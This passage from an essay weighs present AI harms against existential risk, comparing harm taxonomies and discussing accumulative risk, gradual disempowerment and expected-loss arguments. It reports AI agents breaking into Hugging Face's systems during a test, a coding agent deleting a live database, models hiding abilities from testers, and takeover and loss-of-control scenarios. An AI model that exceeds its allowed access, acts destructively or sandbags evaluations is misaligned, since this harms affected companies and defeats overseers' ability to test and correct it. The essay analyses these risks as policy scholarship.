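Percentages show what the taxonomies mention, but not how well they sort actual events. The table below applies five taxonomies to four cases: the Hugging Face break-in, Grok's sexualised images of real women, the $25 million video-call fraud, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. "Two" means a case fits at least two categories about equally well.

| Scheme | Hugging Face break-in | Grok images | Deepfake fraud | Dutch benefits |
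|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal | Two: intentional for the agents, unintentional for OpenAI | Two: users intended the images, while the company's intent is unclear | One: human, intentional, after deployment | Two: human or AI as the cause |
| MIT domain | One: AI system safety | Two: malicious actors; discrimination and toxicity | One: malicious actors | Two: discrimination and toxicity; AI system safety, for the unexplained scores |
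| International AI Safety Report 2026 | One: malfunctions | One: malicious use | One: malicious use | None |
| Shelby and colleagues | None | Two: interpersonal; representational | None that fits well | Three: allocative; representational; social system |
| Critch and Russell | Two: worse than expected; willful indifference | Two: worse than expected; willful indifference | Two: criminal weaponization if the scammers count as creators, otherwise a type that depends on what the software's maker expected | Two: worse than expected; willful indifference |

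Critch and Russell meant their scheme for harm to a whole society, so strictly it covers none of these cases, except perhaps the Dutch one. The last row shows where the cases would go if the scheme covered harm on any scale.

Only six of the 20 placements are straightforward, and three of those belong to the International AI Safety Report, partly because it has just three broad categories. Having fewer categories leads to fewer disputes about placement but gives users less information. The break-in is harder to place within "malfunctions" because it was more than unreliability but fell short of loss of control.

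The fraud is the easiest case to classify by cause, because the scammers plainly meant to steal. It fits awkwardly into Shelby and colleagues' categories, which mostly concern social groups and relationships, because the loser was a company that paid out money once. Their categories work much better for the Dutch families, separating the financial losses from the insult and from the damage to public trust. Their row has no entry for Hugging Face, where the immediate harm was to two companies' computer systems.

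The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has no category for the Dutch scandal because it omits bias. A reader who consulted only that edition could easily conclude that the scandal was not an AI harm.

Only the MIT causal taxonomy classifies harms by timing. The break-in counts as AI-caused, intentional and pre-deployment, because an AI system pursued a goal that led to it during a test, before any customer was involved. Less than 2% of the risks in the repository have that combination, so most writers evidently expected trouble after release. A safety rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not have protected Hugging Face, which is a reason to examine whether safety rules apply inside the laboratory.

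The Grok case shows the main weakness of the same taxonomy, which is that a coder must choose only one answer to each question. If the coder names the users as the cause, the entry is "human, intentional, after deployment", the same as for the fraud, and leaves out that the company built the image editor and published the results. "Other" covers harm that arises from people and AI together, but it also covers cases that nobody understands, so choosing it loses the users' intent as well.

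Critch and Russell ask what a system's creators expected, so their row focuses on OpenAI, the company behind Grok and the Dutch tax authority. It leaves out almost everyone else, including the users who asked for the pictures and the women who appeared in them. The row also lists two answers for every case, mostly because outsiders rarely know what the creators expected.

The MIT domain taxonomy has a category for each of the four cases, though some of the placements are odd. Humiliating and sexual imagery falls under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", in the domain for malicious actors, while child sexual abuse material falls under toxic content, in the domain for discrimination and toxicity. Grok produced images of both women and children. When a risk fits several categories, the MIT team chooses the most relevant one, so a single entry for Grok would leave out either the images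 of women or the images of children. Two entries would cover both, but anyone counting incidents would have to remember that they came from the same event.

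## What separates present harms from existential risks

Two common descriptions of the dispute over the 2023 statements are misleading. One contrasts near-term with long-term harms, but each of those terms covers several different ideas. The other contrasts misuse with existential risk, but misuse is a cause of harm and "existential" describes its scale.

### Four meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

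Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using the two terms for four different things:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from AI systems that exist now, or from much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: will people feel the effects immediately, or far in the future?
- Certainty: is the problem well understood, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher study impacts of every size, or mainly very large ones?

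Each dimension is a spectrum, and writers sometimes switch from one dimension to another within one definition. In a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by their impacts, as those society is "grappling with today", but he defined long-term issues mainly by how advanced the AI's capabilities would have to be, so a harm that today's AI will cause in 30 years fits neither definition.

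Mixing the dimensions also leads people to misunderstand each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to start work on the problem.

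These five cases show how the dimensions come apart:

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the wrong person after a facial-recognition match | Current | Immediate | High | Low |
| A model helps terrorists make a pathogen | Current or slightly better | Soon after release | Disputed | Very high |
| Data centres add to climate change | Current | Over decades | High for the emissions, lower for the final damage | Depends on total warming |
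| Lending software keeps poor families poor | Current | Over generations | Moderate | Moderate |
| A superintelligent system takes control | Much more advanced | Sudden, after an unknown wait | Low | Highest |

The pathogen case involves near-term capabilities and impacts, but it is uncertain and extreme in the way people associate with long-term risks. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes conflicting evidence. One review found that published research did not show that publicly available language models significantly increased the danger, while another study found that recent models could give significant guidance to motivated attackers.

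The evidence on emissions from data centres is good, but the damage is slow. Chin cites a report that the 200 leading digital companies produce 0.8% of the world's energy-related emissions, a good part of it from data centres that power AI. No single day's emissions cause a disaster, so an incident database has no event to record.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest plotting likelihood against impact, as companies do when they manage other risks. They tentatively put bias at very high likelihood with a lower impact than extinction, and runaway AI at low likelihood with a very high impact. This helps separate how certain a harm is from how extreme it is, but likelihood also differs from certainty. We can be certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, while two experts may agree that an AI takeover has a 5% chance and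 still have little evidence for the figure.

The meaning of "advanced" AI also changes over time. In 2020, hundreds of AI agents working together to break into another company's systems would have seemed a long-term concern, but this happened in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Scale and cause

None of the four dimensions covers cause. Adding it gives a grid in which each kind of cause can produce harm at every scale:

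| Scale | Misuse | Malfunction | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or company | Scammers fake a video call and steal $25 million | A coding agent deletes a company's live database | Competitive pressure leads Uber's engineers to switch off emergency braking, and a car kills a pedestrian |
| A country or large group | A government uses facial recognition to persecute a minority | Hospital software overlooks Black patients who need extra care | Trading algorithms interact and share prices crash |
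| Global catastrophe with recovery | Terrorists release an AI-designed pathogen that kills a billion people | A faulty warning system starts a nuclear war | AI weakens nuclear deterrence, and a crisis becomes a war |
| Existential catastrophe | A dictator uses AI to make worldwide rule permanent | A system with the wrong goal takes control for good | Competition drives people to hand over decisions that they can never take back |

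The cases in the top two rows have happened, and the rest are hypothetical. Some cases, such as the Uber crash, could go in more than one column.

Misuse is a cause of harm and existential risk is a level of severity, so the two categories can overlap, just as an infection can be fatal. A biosecurity expert might care about misuse at every level of severity, while someone worried about extinction might care about existential risks from any cause.

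The grid does not show whether harm in the upper rows can lead to harm in the bottom one. In response to the extinction statement, the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by accelerating existing trends such as inequality and unreliable information. He was arguing for concentrating on present problems, but if he is right, some of those problems are also early stages of an existential risk.

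### Current AI as a risk factor

An existential risk factor is something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, propose that AI already plays this role. They draw a graph that links its present effects to the main existential risks, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced AI with the wrong goals. Their chains include these:

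- Information: recommendation systems that maximise engagement spread false and divisive content. People lose trust in their governments, politicians find it harder to compromise, and too few people follow health advice in the next pandemic.
- Rivalry: countries race to lead in AI, which raises tension and makes a nuclear first strike more likely. The race also encourages developers to neglect safety, so an advanced system is more likely to escape control.
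- Surveillance: governments adopt AI surveillance faster than the law restrains it, until a repressive regime becomes impossible to remove.

In the pandemic chain, AI need not create the virus. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century of a pandemic severe enough to threaten civilisation, and a 1% chance that civilisation would never recover from it. If misinformation doubled the chance of never recovering, the existential risk would double too:

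0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000

These figures are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no estimates. They present the links as a hypothesis and deliberately say little about AI's benefits. The same technology might speed up vaccine research and reduce the risk from a pandemic by more than misinformation raises it. Their graph shows how current AI could add to existential risk, but not that it increases that risk overall.

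Critics of the focus on extinction have described similar chains. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, leading to failures of coordination and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals. They also suspect that people who give great weight to the far future underrate risks with long causal chains, though they acknowledge this needs empirical research.

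### Decisive and accumulative risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly connect AI to dangers that people had already identified. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI harms could also combine with one another. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- Decisive: an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them.
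- Accumulative: smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Her main illustration is a story set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The story has these steps:

1. Fake content and personalised propaganda make it nearly impossible for people to agree on basic facts.
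2. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications.
3. Automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance discourages people from speaking freely.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
5. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that no longer trust one another cannot coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

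The trigger in Kasirzadeh's story, an attack on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, although such a society would probably repair the grids. The two hypotheses therefore differ more in why the final event is fatal than in how dramatic it is. In the paperclip story, one system is powerful enough to defeat any response, whereas in Kasirzadeh's, many weaker systems have already damaged the institutions that would have responded.

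The word "accumulative" does not always imply an existential outcome. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses it for risks that develop through repeated everyday interactions with AI. For example, a chatbot that encourages a user's suspicions a little every day could do serious damage without threatening civilisation.

### Gradual disempowerment

In a third account, people permanently lose influence over society without a trigger or a collapse. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen while society's institutions appear to work well.

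The process begins when AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people. Employers replace their workers and then their managers, so people matter less to the economy. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to represent them. Meanwhile, AI produces much of the culture people consume, which could make it harder for them to organise. Each change reinforces the others, because economic power affects politics and culture, and both affect the economy. By the time most people object, their strikes, taxes and votes may matter too little to change anything.

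On this account, making each AI system do what its owner wants is not enough. A company could use a perfectly obedient system to replace its staff, and thousands of other companies could do the same. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could even be extinction, because people need many resources to live and would have lost the power to claim them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that AI with the right goals might make better decisions than people do, and that refusing to hand over control to it could be a serious mistake. Whether a well-run world in which humans no longer decide anything counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what we think humanity's potential includes.

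### Do small harms add up to an irreversible one?

The accumulative argument requires that the harms make one another worse, that institutions fail to recover, and that the final result is permanent. Some of these premises have better evidence than others.

Harms can make one another worse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, false claims about vaccines spread on social media while governments were trying to organise mass vaccination. But harms can also weaken one another. For example, people who have learned to distrust online videos may be harder to mislead with a deepfake.

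Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that increases the danger and leave out most ways people might resist, such as protests, strikes and new laws. He mentions the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who demanded limits on AI in 2023. He also thinks fear of very advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists.

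Resistance does not guarantee recovery, though. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and similar movements was often short-lived, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may become stronger. His examples are good evidence that events would unfold less smoothly than these scenarios suggest, but weaker evidence that they would end well.

Whether damage accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose that AI does h points of damage to a society's institutions each year, and that people repair a fixed share r of the existing damage. The total damage D then levels off when the repairs equal the new damage:

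r × D = h, so D = h ÷ r

If a society takes 2 points of new damage a year and repairs 20% of the total each year, the total never exceeds 10 points. If it repairs only 5%, the total rises towards 40. If institutions break down at 30 points, the society with slower repairs reaches that level after about 27 years.

A real society has no such scale, but the calculation shows why a long list of AI harms doesn't prove that those harms will accumulate. It also shows why interactions between harms matter. If damage to courts and newspapers makes people slower to repair everything else, r falls as D rises.

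Past experience gives some reason to expect that damage will be repaired. Share prices recovered within half an hour of the 2010 flash crash, and the Dutch government eventually compensated parents in the benefits scandal. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. These connections spread damage faster, but they also spread vaccines, money and expertise.

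Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer because they explain why people might become unable to recover from harm. The Dutch parents had lawyers, a parliament and votes. If AI took away the economic importance that gives ordinary people political influence, a government might be able to ignore complaints like theirs indefinitely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with such problems as they emerge, but they could do so only while they still had enough influence.

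Permanence is the hardest premise to support. Kasirzadeh's story ends in war and collapse, but does not rule out that some survivors could rebuild. For gradual disempowerment, Jedlička points out that the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and are adopting AI in different ways, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once. A country that kept people in charge could help others recover, but it might also fall behind its rivals economically and have to copy them. Jedlička grants that humanity could lose control permanently.

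Estimates of the overall probability are little more than guesses. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* puts this route at about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. The case that damage will accumulate is considerably stronger than the case that it will be irreversible. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her argument, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which fits the present evidence better.

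### Does every social problem become existential?

If rights violations and misinformation can lead to extinction, perhaps almost anything can. For example, poor schools produce badly informed voters, who may elect a government that mishandles a pandemic. By this reasoning, poor schools are an existential risk factor, and if that label applies to every social problem, it doesn't help us choose between them.

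*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an online discussion, describes a related puzzle in which a pandemic kills much of humanity and a war then destroys what is left of civilisation. People usually call pandemics existential risks and wars risk factors, but here the war completes the destruction. One commenter suggests that almost every existential risk might also be a risk factor, and vice versa.

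It helps to label present harms and existential risks separately. Liu, Lauta and Maas study the vulnerabilities behind existential risk, and distinguish those that exist because nobody has acted from those that people created, either through inadequate action or on purpose. A neglected health service can be one of these vulnerabilities without being an existential risk itself.

The size of the effect also matters. An AI harm should be called an existential risk factor only if removing it would noticeably reduce the chance of catastrophe. Similarly, many things affect the heart slightly, but doctors single out smoking because its effect is large. Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction, noting that not all social risks have existential implications and that her story uses those with the potential for significant systemic impact.

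This reply is sound in principle, but nobody can yet apply it with much confidence, because we cannot compare millions of civilisations the way doctors compare the health of millions of smokers and non-smokers. Kasirzadeh proposes computer simulations and monitoring for early warning signs, but leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how to validate models of the feedback between harms. Until someone can estimate the size of these effects, the objection is a good reason to ask for a specific causal chain before calling any social problem existential.

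### Writing the chain down

Chin offers a way to do this, called risk pathway modelling. Each model starts with a hazard, which leads to an event and then to a consequence. Chin applies it to six catastrophic risks:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | A model with the relevant abilities | Someone releases a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
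| Cyberattack | A model that can attack computer systems | An attack takes place | Damage to infrastructure, disrupted supplies or international conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | It creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
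| Geopolitical conflict | An unstable international situation | Almost any trigger | War |

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether someone intends the harm, whether it involves one AI agent or several, and whether it develops linearly or through feedback. A biological attack is intentional and develops fairly linearly. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and depends on feedback.

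These differences affect where people can intervene. To prevent a biological attack, a developer can limit what a model can do. Limiting capabilities is much harder in the case of gradual loss of control, because the hazard is capable AI, which most people want. Chin therefore recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are met.

The causal steps in decisive scenarios are not necessarily better documented than those in accumulative ones. Chin takes the steps for sudden loss of control from a work of fiction and observes that arguments for this risk typically leave out the physical steps to catastrophe. Anyone who rejects accumulative risk as vague should expect the same detail from decisive scenarios.

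The chain for gradual loss of control shows how such a check might work. In Chin's example, capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. We can ask what evidence there is for each link and what could break it:

| Link | Evidence to look for | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI leads to widespread use | How many employers adopt it, and for which tasks | Regulation, high costs or customers who prefer people |
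| Widespread use displaces workers | Job losses that other causes cannot explain | New kinds of work |
| Displaced workers cannot afford necessities | Falling incomes among people who lose their jobs | Income support paid for by taxes |
| Humans lose autonomy for good | Failed attempts to reverse the change | Elections, strikes and courts that still work |

The evidence for displacement is still mixed, as the Bank of Korea's figures on youth employment show. The last row adds the words "for good" to Chin's chain, which ends with the loss of autonomy. A temporary loss would be terrible but not existential.

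Chin does not assign probabilities, but a written chain makes it possible to try. If the four links had chances of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier ones had already happened, the chance of the whole chain would be:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.019, or about 2%

If better income support reduced the third figure from 30% to 10%, the risk from this path would fall from 2% to about 0.6%. These numbers are again invented. Other paths could lead to the same outcome, so a low risk from one path does not mean that the total risk is low.

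In one such path, people never become poor. Chin bases the example on gradual disempowerment, but the process Kulveit and colleagues describe depends more on influence than on income. Generous payments would keep displaced workers fed and housed, which would break Chin's chain at the third link. But they would not give those workers any way to stop a government that no longer needed them from ending the payments.

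## Whether existential risk deserves priority and whether it distracts from present harms

A causal chain shows how a catastrophe might happen, but not how much money or legislative time to spend on preventing it. People who want to give existential risk priority usually argue from expected loss, the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. Critics answer that this ranks the risks wrongly. Many also say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, which could be true even if the ranking were right.

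### The expected-loss argument

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Other things being equal, the greater a risk's expected loss, the more we should do about it.
2. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.
3. Human extinction would be an enormous loss.
4. The probability that AI will cause it is not negligible.
5. People can reduce that probability at a reasonable cost.
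6. Reducing it should therefore be a priority.

Suppose that the probability is 0.1%. Counting only people now alive, the expected loss is:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths

Some estimates are much higher. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. If all of that 5% were extinction, the expected loss would be 400 million deaths, but some respondents may have had other disasters in mind.

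Premise 5 gets the least attention, but the conclusion depends on it. Expected loss measures how bad a problem is, while a government choosing between two programmes needs to know what its next $100 million would achieve. These invented figures show how much that can vary:

| Programme costing $100 million | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Safer hospital software that is certain to save 10,000 people | 10,000 | $10,000 |
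| Research that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| Research that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million | 800 | $125,000 |

Whether research on existential risk is a bargain or a poor use of money depends on how much it reduces the risk, and nobody can yet measure the difference between a reduction of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 10 million.

A more modest argument avoids this problem. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", argues that if a possible disaster is big enough, even a low probability is a reason to take it seriously. Taking a risk seriously might require only a few research groups and some monitoring, much less than making it a global priority would.

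### Unreliable probabilities and tiny chances

One objection is that estimates of existential risk are guesses. Swoboda and colleagues observe that leading AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one group of experts must be fundamentally wrong.

Uncertainty does not justify treating the risk as zero, however. If you think there is an even chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is nil, and an even chance that it is 0.2%, your overall estimate is:

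0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The expected loss is again eight million deaths. This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore the risk, but a much weaker argument that the risk should come first. An estimate of 0.001% would be just as hard to refute, and it would reduce the expected loss to 80,000 deaths.

Some sceptics, including Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that the risk is low because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. To do without us it would need a fully automated economy, and to kill us it would need something like control of weapons of mass destruction. They call the steps towards either of these "checkpoints", at which people could see the danger and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a system far more intelligent than people could make money on financial markets or manipulate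 people into helping it. They agree that people will have chances to intervene, but say it is contentious what those chances are.

OpenAI's agents controlled no weapons or factories when they broke into Hugging Face, so they were far from the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe. But their attack lasted for days, which makes it harder to assume that people will always notice a problem and stop it in time.

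Another objection to giving existential risk priority is that the argument lets tiny chances of enormous losses outweigh everything else. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would outweigh any ordinary problem.

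This objection works better against some versions of the argument than others. Suppose that a programme has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it saves an expected 0.008 lives, and nobody would fund it. If we also count Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the result is very different:

10^16 × 10^-12 = 10,000 lives

The programme would then be worth more than one certain to save 9,000 people. Most people would find this absurd, which is a good reason not to rely on very small probabilities multiplied by very large populations. The argument about people now alive doesn't need such numbers, because a 0.1% chance of dying is well within the range of risks that people insure against.

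Richards and colleagues also argue that researchers who really believed in the danger would want to halt all AI research or bomb data centres, and that since most do not, they must think extinction is very unlikely. This inference is weak. People may keep working on a technology they think is dangerous because they expect large benefits from it, or because a rival would carry on without them.

### The claims of people already hurt

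Ranking harms by expected loss treats every life as interchangeable, whether or not anyone has wronged the person. The Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits had a claim against the tax authority, and the state would have owed them the money even if spending it on AI safety research could have saved more expected lives.

Several critics fear that prioritizing extinction risk would come at the expense of people alive today. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns that a dogmatic believer in the importance of the far future would willingly sacrifice people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* connects the objection to inequality between countries. It argues that wealthy people in the global North who treat existential risk as the most important risk are "minimizing future suffering while remaining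 ignorant of actual suffering".

One reply is that people who have suffered from AI would also die in an extinction, so preventing it protects them too. Another is that claims of justice are usually against particular organisations. The Dutch state owed the parents compensation, and a company whose software causes a wrongful arrest may owe the victim damages, but neither debt has to be paid from a budget for safety research.

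These replies apply better to compensation than to prevention. Legislators and civil servants who draft a law against biased benefits software may have to put off other work. Protecting future victims of discrimination can therefore compete with work on extinction risk, even if compensating past victims mostly does not.

### The case for putting present harms first

In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list harms already documented, including discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They also list the traumatic work of contractors who label violent and abusive material so that chatbots can avoid it. They want policy to be based on research into such harms, and say too much AI research comes from companies that keep their data secret.

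They also think warnings of doom help the companies. *The AI Con*, their book, treats these warnings as a clever form of hype, according to Horgan's summary in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*. The warnings imply that AI is extraordinarily powerful and make the people who build it into heroes whom everyone else must trust. Myers West and Kak make a related complaint in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, that much discussion of AI is far removed from how people use it.

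Richards and colleagues also argue that we know more about how to address present harms. Researchers have studied these harms rigorously and proposed remedies, whereas predicting how a superintelligent system might manipulate people does not lead to any concrete regulation. Training people to recognise AI scams would help now and might also make it harder for a future system to manipulate them.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) challenges the category of catastrophe itself. It draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West takes the white, middle-class man to represent all of humanity. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm counts as a "catastrophe" or as mere "bias" depends on who suffers it rather than how severe it is. They argue that racism against Black people has been catastrophic for centuries, and that a field that claims to protect humanity cannot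 leave it out.

The case for prioritizing present harms is that they are real, that people know how to reduce many of them, and that those who suffer them have waited long enough. It doesn't require proof that extinction is impossible. It also doesn't depend on Hanna and Bender's low opinion of the technology, since a wrongful arrest is just as wrong when the software is more capable. In 2024 they compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toys that give random answers to questions, which is a poor description of agents that can now break into another company's computers.

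The weakest part of the case is the hope that work on present harms will also address existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues examine a version of this idea called the Argument from Human Frailty, which holds that AI becomes dangerous through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so if we deal with those failings, we need not devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover. They reply that we may have to study those scenarios to find out which failings matter most. For example, a hospital that checks its software for racial bias won't learn from those checks whether a model hides its abilities from testers.

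Giving priority to documented harm also favours harm that is easy to document. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes "trajectory neglect", in which assessments focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents and so underestimate damage that builds up with long use. Both those who prioritise existential risk and those who prioritise present harms can make this mistake.

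### The distraction argument

Whether existential risk deserves priority depends partly on values, but whether talking about it harms other work is a factual question that many people have answered without looking for evidence. Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that these effects distract from the real harms of today's AI. Their assessment of each effect was mostly negative:

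| Alleged effect | Assessment by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Investment rose, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and more money could also support work on present harms |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | They are prominent because they were already rich and powerful, as in other industries, and talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulation |
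| AI companies frame public discussion around future risks | There is little evidence that they do so consistently, and it would be a risky way to avoid regulation |
| Political leaders concentrate on possible future AI | Recent laws and orders suggest otherwise |

It is hard to establish from investment figures whether fear of extinction attracted investors. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT attracted the money and that rapid development then made people more worried about extinction. This is plausible, but the lack of evidence that fear attracted investors doesn't show that it played no part.

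Their examples for the fourth effect are out of date. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, but a year later he signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The examples are now weak evidence against distraction, though these changes don't prove that it happened, since a state can regulate both deepfakes and catastrophic risk.

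The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so that more for one risk means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about one danger of a technology may make people more alert to its other dangers. They accept that some distraction is possible and conclude only that the argument is "largely unsupported". One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

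### Three experiments with news headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Nobody took part more than once.

In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductory texts, about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

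Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the group that read about existential risks should have given immediate risks lower ratings. These were the effects of reading about existential risks on ratings of immediate ones:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
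|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They adjusted their p-values for the number of tests, because three or four tests would have fallen below 0.05 by chance even if none of the headlines had any effect (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

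Only one of the seven results suggests that existential risk distracts from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The third experiment had more participants and found a small change in the opposite direction, so the drop was probably due to chance. However, participants in the third experiment rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each kind.

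The headlines about existential risk did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Participants in every group of the third experiment still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or".

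This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm as very worrying, whereas someone dividing a fixed budget cannot increase funding for all of them.

### What happens to agendas, money and law

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, note that findings about individuals don't show what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Suppose every member of a parliamentary committee is equally worried about biased software and about extinction. If the committee has time for one inquiry and chooses extinction, it won't investigate bias, even though its members care about it as much as before. Richards and colleagues describe the same limit when they write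 that governments can pass only so many laws a year.

The best-known attempt to look at institutions is a 2023 review by Grunewald, on which Swoboda and colleagues rely. It examines five kinds of evidence from the months after extinction became a popular subject:

- Policy: Biden's order dealt with many present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit, though, three of the four discussions about risks concerned subjects related to existential risk.
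- Searches: when Google searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually varied, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and those about the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- Followers: prominent critics of present AI harms seem to have gained Twitter followers faster than before.
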